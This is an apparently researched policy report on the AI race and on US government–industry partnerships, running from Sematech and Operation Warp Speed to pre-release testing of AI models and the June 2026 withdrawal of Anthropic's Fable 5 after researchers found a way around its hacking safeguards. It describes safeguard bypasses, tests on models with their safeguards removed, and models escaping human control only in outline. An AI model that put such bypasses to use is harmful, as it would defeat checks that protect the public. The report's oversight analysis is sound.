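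Even if China could buy the shares, it might lose them when it most needed reassurance. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Beijing has to assume that Washington would freeze China's shares in a war over Taiwan. The shares could make peacetime competition less bitter, but they would offer little protection against such a war, the prospect of which drives much of the military race.

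Investment returns would also do little to make up for military weakness. The US government could keep the company's best models for its own armed forces, whoever owned the shares. Bostrom thinks China might build its own AI for this reason, even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted Washington to respect its property. In the single-company version, the United States might also restrict rivals' access to chips, so China would be helping to finance a company whose Chinese competitors Washington was holding back.

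Foreign investment could even speed up the race by giving the company more money for chips. Bostrom hopes influential shareholders would oppose a government seizure, but they might oppose a safety pause too.

A rival would value votes more than dividends, but Bostrom's illustration allows shares to carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If AGI Corp had 100 shares, and its founders held one with 1,000 votes while the others had one vote each, the founders would control 91 percent of the votes. A country with 20 ordinary shares would be entitled to a fifth of the profits but have less than 2 percent of the votes.

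Bostrom suggests a stronger protection that does not depend on votes. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send approval messages to the company's data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut down the data centres by withholding theirs. As one of the nine, China would have some real power, but it would need five others to act with it and would need to be sure that the Americans had no copy of the model running elsewhere.

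### What Anthropic offered its shareholders

Investors in an AI company may get little control over it. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, with a share structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, Fortune reports, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

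All the other shareholders together could therefore never outvote the founders on those matters. Fortune reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that voting power. A Chinese fund that bought a fifth of the company would have a large financial interest but could not stop a model's release.

This arrangement may improve safety because trustees who own no stock have less reason to rush a release than investors who want quick growth. If Anthropic gave ordinary shareholders more power in order to reassure foreign governments, investors who want it to move faster would also gain power. Bostrom's model could reserve extra votes for governments that agree to rules on responsible AI, but the US government would have to trust those governments with influence over an American company.

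The protection is not permanent. According to Fortune, the founders' control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A foreign government would therefore have to judge both who controls Anthropic today and who might control it several years from now.

The founders and the trust also could not protect foreign shareholders from the US government. Pentagon officials had already threatened to use Anthropic's software without its consent, and a foreign investor could not have stopped them with a shareholder vote or a board seat.

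A public listing could still help rivals understand what an American company is doing. Companies listed on American exchanges must publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to their business. Bostrom mentions this disclosure as a reason for AI companies to stay private, since competitors might learn too much. Foreign officials can read the documents without buying a share and see roughly how much the company spends, but not when its next large training run will begin or what its safety tests have found.

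## Partnerships built for speed: Sematech, Operation Warp Speed and the Genesis Mission

The US government has also formed partnerships with industry to reach a technological goal sooner. This is nearly the opposite of the purpose of foreign ownership, which is supposed to make a rival less afraid of losing. The chip consortium Sematech tried to catch up with Japan, Operation Warp Speed tried to produce Covid-19 vaccines within months, and the Genesis Mission is trying to speed up science with AI. The first two are old enough that we can judge whether they worked and how other countries responded.

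### Sematech and the rivalry with Japan

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). American makers of chipmaking equipment were losing ground too. GAO had earlier found that Japanese companies' share of world equipment sales rose from 26 percent in 1983 to about 40 percent in 1988. Pentagon advisers warned in 1987 that the decline could become a matter of national security.

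That year American chip companies began to form Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) trace the consortium's cooperative structure to Japanese projects of the late 1970s, which Americans believed had greatly improved Japan's chipmaking.

Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the Defense Department matched the total, up to $100 million a year. The limits favoured big companies, since a firm with $50 million in sales would have paid 2 percent and one with $3 billion only half a percent. Members also lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff, who worked together in Austin, Texas. Sematech worked on manufacturing methods at first and later spent much of its budget helping American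 suppliers build better equipment. It did not design or sell chips, and its members could still do any research they liked on their own.

Sematech's member companies were in charge of it. The Pentagon's research agency attended board meetings without being a member, and Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme. GAO approved of this arrangement because the companies knew their own weaknesses and were paying at least half the cost. Only American-owned firms could join. Sematech turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988, although accounts differ on whether it was NEC or a subsidiary of Hitachi. In the early years, suppliers that developed equipment with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year.

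### What Sematech did to research spending

A consortium can raise or lower its members' research spending. Companies tend to neglect research that also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, and a consortium can commit them all to do more of it. But it can also reduce spending by letting members share work that each was doing separately. If 14 companies were each spending $10 million on the same experiment, they could run it once together and spend $10 million in total instead of $140 million.

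To find out which effect was stronger, Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared research spending as a share of sales between Sematech members and non-members. They used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's members, and allowed for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the previous year, its age and industry-wide ups and downs.

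Joining Sematech seemed to reduce a company's research spending by roughly 1.4 percent of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, about $300 million less than Irwin and Klenow estimated they would have spent without Sematech. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were mainly sharing work, and that the government had no reason to subsidize this because companies profit from sharing anyway.

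The estimate is much less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of figures and printed one estimate as a drop of 1.04 percentage points when it should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies had no direct part in making chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, the margins of error became very large. They still think Sematech probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but they say this does not settle whether it deserved a subsidy. The only sign of its value they consider certain is that most members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996.

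Sematech promised that the United States would regain world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected American equipment to be about as good as Japan's by then, but it expected Japanese companies to still make chips more cheaply because fewer of theirs were defective. The American industry did recover, though Irwin and Klenow point out that it also benefited from a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

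### How the chip race cooled

Sematech copied a Japanese idea, and Flamm and Wang report that it then greatly influenced a new generation of Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s. This apparent cycle of each side responding to the other soon weakened. In 1995 Sematech decided to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers. By 1999 it had become International Sematech, and a few years later five of its 13 members were foreign.

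American companies let foreign companies join only after they had recovered, and the full merger with the international body came after the Pentagon had stopped funding Sematech. They also had less to fear than a country that falls behind in AI might. A Japanese lead in chips threatened profits, jobs and some military supplies, but few people thought it would leave the United States at Japan's mercy.

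AI companies could pool safety research as chipmakers pooled manufacturing research through Sematech. Sematech's members found that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, and AI developers may well be in the same position. But Sematech's rules did not restrict how members used the money they saved. An AI company that saved money by sharing safety research could spend it on a larger training run. A safety consortium would therefore need to require members to keep their total safety spending at an agreed level.

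### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

A vaccine developer normally tests a vaccine on a few people, then on thousands, and waits for good results before starting large-scale production. This saves money if the vaccine fails, but it takes years. In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, in which the health and defence departments worked with six vaccine developers to do several of these steps at once. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

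The government used advance purchases, agreeing to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) shows that these contracts divided the risk in different ways. Pfizer took no federal money for development, so it would bear the cost if its vaccine failed. Its contract guaranteed a buyer for 100 million doses at $19.50 each, but the government would pay only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and as Pfizer delivered the doses.

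The government gave Moderna more help, starting with $430 million for trials and other development work. It then agreed to pay $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses. Moderna would receive this purchase money in instalments as it reached set milestones, even without an authorised vaccine. It would earn another $3 a dose, or $300 million in all, if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which they did in December 2020.

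Such payments allowed companies to make large quantities of doses while the trials were still running, knowing that they might have to throw the doses away. Companies also overlapped the trials. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), every company that had begun its large final trial by January 2021 had done so before completing its first small one. One company reviewed results in three weeks instead of the usual six months.

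The table shows each company's first production award, which bought 100 million doses in every case, and the total doses the government had ordered by April 2021.

| Company | First production award | Total doses ordered | Authorised by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | 300 million | Yes |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | 300 million | Yes |
| Janssen | $1 billion | 100 million | Yes |
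| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | 300 million | No |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | No |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | 100 million | No |

The government had promised more than half of the money in these first awards to companies that did not yet have a vaccine authorised in the United States. It accepted this because nobody could tell in advance which vaccines would work. By mid-March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion to Operation Warp Speed as a whole.

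The first two vaccines were about 95 percent effective in trials, and companies had developed them faster than any previous vaccine. Manufacturing was slower. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 and 226 million by the end of March, so the operation narrowly missed its original timetable.

### Fast without being reckless

Operation Warp Speed gives some hope that a hurried project can still be careful. It saved much of its time by risking money, and all six developers tested their vaccines on small groups before starting large trials. But they did take some scientific shortcuts. At least half of them began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and the first authorisations relied on a typical follow-up of two months, while a full licence usually requires at least six.

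The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also reject a vaccine. It was part of the health department, one of the partners, but the law required it to judge the evidence before anyone could use a vaccine. On April 13, 2021, it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the use of Janssen's vaccine because six people had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot. The government had ordered 100 million doses.

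The government had less power over the companies. It had no rights to most of the inventions behind the vaccines. Five of the six contracts allowed it to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company chose to stop production or went bankrupt, but not if the company raised its price. The sixth, Pfizer's, did not allow this in any case, and Pfizer did not have to let federal officials watch production in its factories. Companies kept the most control when they least needed the government's money. Frontier AI developers would have a bargaining position similar to Pfizer's because they raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

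### The scramble for doses

Other countries saw the advance purchases differently. CSIS's *Is It Possible to Avert Chaos in the Vaccine Scramble* describes how the most powerful governments invested billions of dollars in separate deals with drug companies. *How vaccine nationalism could extend the pandemic* (Paton, 2021) reported that by January 2021 these deals were starting to benefit Britain, the United States and Canada while much of the world waited. The European Union was about to tighten its rules on vaccine exports, which risked setting off wider protectionism.

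Supplies caused another quarrel. Under the Defense Production Act, an American agency can give a contract a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill it before other orders. By December 2020, 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies had such ratings. A foreign vaccine factory that used the same supplier could have to wait longer for its order.

Bown and Bollyky (2021) argue that these contracts were a response to global shortages and did not cause them. But the terms were secret, so critics abroad could blame the United States when their own supplies ran late, and the partnership looked more selfish than it may have been. *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, by the economist Chad Bown, notes that factories in the European Union and India soon overtook American ones in doses produced. Bown (2023) proposes an international agreement on vaccine supplies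 with enforceable limits on export restrictions.

So Operation Warp Speed did what it was set up to do and worsened the competition between countries over who would get scarce doses and ingredients first. No government had reason to fear that another country's vaccine would work. In the race models' terms, enmity was close to zero, and a British success was good news in Washington because it meant fewer infections. An AI partnership could cause conflict both over scarce supplies and over fear of a rival's success. If it took priority over other buyers of advanced chips, allies would resent it for the same reason they resented the vaccine contracts, and China would also have to worry about what the partnership was building.

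### A Warp Speed for AI

Some people want to take the same approach to advanced AI. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes a partnership to build "AIR-10", an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal, set tests for meeting it, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from spies and bring in allies. Laye is certain this would succeed within a year.

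The proposal came after a forecasting workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role in building such a system. Many doubted that Washington could run a project like the Manhattan Project, because AI talent is specialized and dispersed and private companies already lead the field. But they saw a gap in those companies' defences against espionage that the government could help fill.

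Laye's proposal adopts the parts of Operation Warp Speed that sped up development but leaves out the FDA's role. His tests would show whether the companies had built AIR-10, but not whether it was safe to run. A system that does ten years of research in one year would also leave regulators very little time to catch up.

Advance purchases would also add less for AI than they did for vaccines. In 2020 the government paid companies to take a financial risk they might otherwise have avoided. AI companies already take a similar risk when they build data centres before they know how good the next model will be. To copy the useful part of Warp Speed, a government could instead pay in advance for things the market neglects, such as safety tests throughout development and secure data centres.

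### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI for scientific research, on November 24, 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and data in one platform, train AI models for particular sciences, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

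The Department of Energy has resources that AI companies can't easily buy. Its 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the government holds what the White House calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. The department can also offer laboratories where AI-directed robots run experiments. Companies are to contribute AI models, data, cloud computing and expertise. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

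The government sets the agenda. The energy secretary runs the platform and draws up a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and the president's science adviser provides overall leadership. The order leaves open who will profit, but requires the energy secretary to write policies on who owns and can sell inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI.

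The White House presented the Genesis Mission as part of a "race for global technology dominance" and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, although it is not a project to build AGI and much of it could benefit people everywhere. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) reports that officials described it as the largest effort of its kind since the Apollo space programme but gave no estimate of the cost. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) used milder language about competitiveness and set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research.

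The order does not name China, but officials in Beijing could easily infer that China is the other competitor in the race it describes. They would also read that the platform will draw on national security sites and that its goals include "global strategic leadership". Anyone who already suspects a hidden weapons programme will see the comparison with the atomic bomb as further evidence. China would be much less alarmed if the White House had described the work simply as research on fusion and better batteries.

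Some of the work could also speed up the AI race directly. Semiconductors are on the list of priority fields, and better chips would make it cheaper to train frontier models. The order has detailed requirements for cybersecurity and vetting users but none for testing the models for dangerous abilities, even though biotechnology and nuclear technology are two of the fields where such abilities would matter most.

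By its own timetable, the department had until August 21, 2026 to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge. Its first annual report was due by November 24, 2026 and had to cover scientific advances, prototypes and the results of the partnerships. The report goes to the president, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. Foreign governments and American taxpayers may therefore hear much more about the mission's ambitions than about its results.

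A breakthrough in fusion or drug design would take more than a year, so a first report with few results would not prove that the Genesis Mission had failed. Beijing could respond to the announcement alone, before the mission produces any results.

### The AI Grand Bargain

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) proposes a broader partnership, covering the whole AI industry. The government would give AI companies energy, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies would help the government understand and use AI. Buchanan and Collins both worked on AI policy in Joe Biden's White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

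Buchanan and Collins treat energy as the most urgent need. They cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as all of Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020, while China now generates more than twice as much electricity and has in some months installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for new power stations and the government to speed up permits and grid connections. Otherwise, they warn, companies may train their models in the Gulf states, where a displeased host government could switch them off.

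The case for immigration is that the United States relies on AI researchers born abroad. A Georgetown University study found that they made up 70 percent of the country's top AI researchers between 2010 and 2021. Buchanan and Collins criticize the Trump administration for putting a $100,000 fee on applications for the main visa for skilled workers, and fear that some of the people it deters will go to China.

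The government would warn companies about foreign hacking, help them vet staff and advise them on protecting secrets such as model weights and the techniques that let a company get more out of each chip. These techniques are especially valuable to China, which is short of advanced chips.

In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI for uses such as cyber operations, logistics and weapons design. Britain and France invented the tank, Buchanan and Collins recall, but Germany was first to master it. Buchanan and Collins also want rules against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses, partly because companies and the public would not trust the arrangement without them.

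Their preferred model is the American railways of the nineteenth century. Private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government handled permits and set standards for track widths, brakes and couplings, a modest role compared with running the project itself. Unlike the railway companies, however, AI companies would have to give the military their best systems under the bargain, and a foreign government would notice that requirement first.

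### When success makes the race worse

A partnership can meet all its goals and still increase racing pressure, because its purpose may be to beat a rival. Officials will judge such a partnership by how quickly it delivers and how far ahead it gets. They may never ask whether it made a rival more anxious, and nobody in the partnership is accountable if it did.

Whether a partnership can finish its work depends largely on how its founders define success. Operation Warp Speed had an absolute goal, a certain number of doses, so its work would be done once there was enough vaccine. Sematech's founders wanted to lead the world, but its members were satisfied with much less, and federal funding ended after about eight years. In 1992, GAO noted that the government had no criteria for deciding when to leave such a consortium and recommended that it set some. The Genesis order sets a relative goal,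 "dominance", which can never be fully achieved while a rival keeps improving.

A partnership also needs someone with a reason to stop it, a role the FDA filled for vaccines. Under the AI Grand Bargain, the government would help companies expand, buy their products for its armed forces and test their models for danger. Those roles can conflict, because an agency that finds a serious fault in a model the Pentagon is waiting for will come under pressure from both partners to play it down.

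The parts of the bargain affect the race differently. More electricity speeds up American development, while military use makes it more frightening. Immigration also speeds up American companies, and it can slow China's if the same researchers would otherwise have worked there. Protection from spies widens the American lead without making anyone faster, because China has to do more of the work itself.

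### Does a secure lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of a faster American programme can reply that moving quickly now would build a long lead, which would give the country time to be careful later.

Buchanan and Collins make a version of this argument. They believe keeping and extending the lead would prevent some dangers, such as authoritarian states using AI to reshape the world. But they concede that it would not by itself prevent others, such as accidents or a single user making a new pathogen. For those, the government might need sweeping rules, even if the rules slowed innovation. Officials who had worked closely with AI companies would be better able to write them.

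However, some ways of extending a lead leave less time for safety research. The example below uses invented numbers, with the United States three years from superintelligence and China four.

| | Months until US gets there | Months until China gets there | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partnership | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| US speeds up, China doesn't respond | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| US speeds up, China responds | 30 | 40 | 10 |
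| US stops theft at its usual speed | 36 | 54 | 18 |

Speeding up lengthens the American lead by six months if China doesn't respond. If it does, the lead may shrink, and both countries reach superintelligence sooner. Stopping theft gives the United States the same 18-month lead as the best case for speeding up, and gives safety researchers six more months before anyone reaches superintelligence. China might respond to better security too, by spending more on its own research or, as Katzke and Futerman fear, by attacking a project it can no longer spy on. But it would have to cut 14 months from its 54-month timeline to arrive as early as in the third row.

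The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to be careful. Sematech offers a little support for this, since American companies became more willing to work with foreign companies once they had caught up. But sharing the cost of new equipment also saved everyone money. An AI company with a year's lead has a commercial reason not to wait, because it can earn a great deal by releasing its model during that year.

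A government that intends to use a lead in AI for safety work could publicly commit to doing so before it has the lead. The US government could state how far ahead American companies must be before they slow down, what safety work they would do with the time, and who would have the authority to make them wait. China would have some reason to doubt such a promise, but it would at least know that the race was supposed to end. Neither the Genesis order nor the AI Grand Bargain includes such a commitment.

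## Government testing of AI models before release in the United States

The Genesis Mission brings companies' models into government laboratories but sets no tests for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department is mainly responsible for that testing. For almost two years, companies gave CAISI their models voluntarily and decided for themselves what to release. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own.

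### CAISI's agreements with companies

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public still could not use, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

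In pre-release testing, a company gives the government access to a finished or nearly finished model so that officials can look for dangerous abilities. Developers often give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and testers want to know what would happen if somebody got past the refusal. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities.

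Testing gives companies the benefit of government resources they can't buy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. But the agreements gave CAISI no veto. NIST describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements", so a company could ignore CAISI's advice.

NIST also says that the agreements help the government understand the state of international AI competition. Tests for dangers therefore also help show how far ahead American companies are. In some of the race models, knowing the size of its lead makes a leader less careful.

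### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's change of approach to that announcement. President Trump was due to sign an order on testing on May 21, but the White House postponed the ceremony because of concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The original draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave it 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review period was apparently shortened because of the same concerns about competitiveness.

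The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else on a list of "trusted partners".
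3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get access to the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

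Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tried to escape human control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order also puts intelligence and security agencies in charge of a process that CAISI, a civilian body, had led. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director.

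The order says its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without relying on an existing law, which the order does not do, or persuading Congress to pass a new one. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not use the order to challenge the decision in court.

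### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at about 1 p.m., the White House called Anthropic and demanded that it disable both models within roughly 90 minutes, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

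The government normally uses export controls to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreigners, but in this case it also used one to recall a product from the American market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of its kind.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's usefulness for hacking. The seriousness of the weakness is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method gave access only to routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could do the same things. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the government never published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders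 have only Anthropic's technical account.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of the original safeguards even though the department had treated them as too weak to leave on the market.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests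 more often. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Before the launch, Anthropic had let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The company had roughly followed the voluntary system, yet it lost the model within three days. Companies may conclude from this that early testing gives them little protection. The episode also supports the view that testing before release will never be enough. Outsiders found a weakness that the testing had not fixed, so a government also needs some way to act after release.

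Some observers doubted that security was the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it had been feuding with over military uses of its models. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

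Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited a model release that it had planned to open to everyone. This makes a simple grudge less likely. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced three versions of GPT-5.6 on June 26 but gave access to only about 20 companies. OpenAI told officials which companies were taking part.

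OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's product in an afternoon. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the GPT-5.6 case that Washington was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

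Neither delay took place under the voluntary framework, because the agencies had not finished writing it. The agencies had used 24 of their 60 days when OpenAI began its preview.

### The secret framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished its AI framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to press reports, companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review on agreed security terms. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies would cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces".

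The framework's exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because their releases are the hardest to undo. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Exempting open models may be realistic, since a ban would be hard to enforce after thousands of people have downloaded the file, but that makes it more important to test them before release.

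Officials were also privately agreeing on safeguards with companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on these talks in August and on lawmakers' complaints that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc". Technology companies were offering ideas partly to keep their federal contracts.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that none of the framework had been made public by September 10. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement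 that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter dated October 30, which became news in early November, the government said it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It did have to provide an index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the contents:

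| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | July 31, 2026 |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24, 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may use a model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 |

Five weeks before the framework was finished, officials began telling companies which customers could have early access, and they sent more than two such messages a week on average. The government says it drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had given it. It therefore knows who many of the companies' important customers are, and it helps to decide which of them get the newest models first. A bank benefits if it can use such a model to find its own weaknesses a month before its competitors can do the same, but nobody outside the process knows how to qualify for early access.

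### Is it a licence?

Licensing usually involves a published standard, an official who can refuse permission, and a way to appeal. The American system has an official who can refuse permission, but no published standard or way to appeal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this system de facto licensing and lists some of what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

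Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' analysis, which sets out the argument more fully. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one, because the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model to the public. The use of export controls against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries about what a president could do with this power in secret, such as giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

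In a related argument, the free-market James Madison Institute says that officials who control the release of a new model can demand concessions, because the company earns nothing from the model until release. Officials might start with reasonable safety conditions and later ask for changes to what the model says about politics.

This may not amount to a licence. The government is not known to have blocked any American model permanently, and both companies got their models back on the market within three weeks. No American developer has publicly refused a request and then fought the consequences in court. If a court ruled that export controls could not be used in this way, the threat would disappear and the framework would become voluntary again. Because the partnership depends on an untested threat, it could change suddenly, which is a problem for companies and foreign governments.

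### Who should be able to stop a release?

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order. The blueprint would require developers to submit the most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the tests, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

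Publicity would put some pressure on companies under this design. A company that ignored a warning would have to say so publicly. If the model later caused serious harm, the published warning could be used against the company in court, since OpenAI opposes giving developers blanket protection from lawsuits. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised evaluation, so a company that avoided testing would lose some government business.

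The deadline is the plan's weakness, because Congress could disable the whole system without repealing it by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time. OpenAI's blueprint also conflicts with its own principle that democratic institutions should decide the pace of AI development, since it leaves each release decision to the company. CAISI would have far less power over AI models than the FDA had over vaccines during Operation Warp Speed.

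Anthropic would go further. In its statement on the night of the withdrawal, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. It later asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a veto could also have stopped Fable 5, but the government would have had to give its evidence and apply a known standard.

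Anthropic is working on part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They propose to score each newly discovered way around a model's safeguards on four things:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

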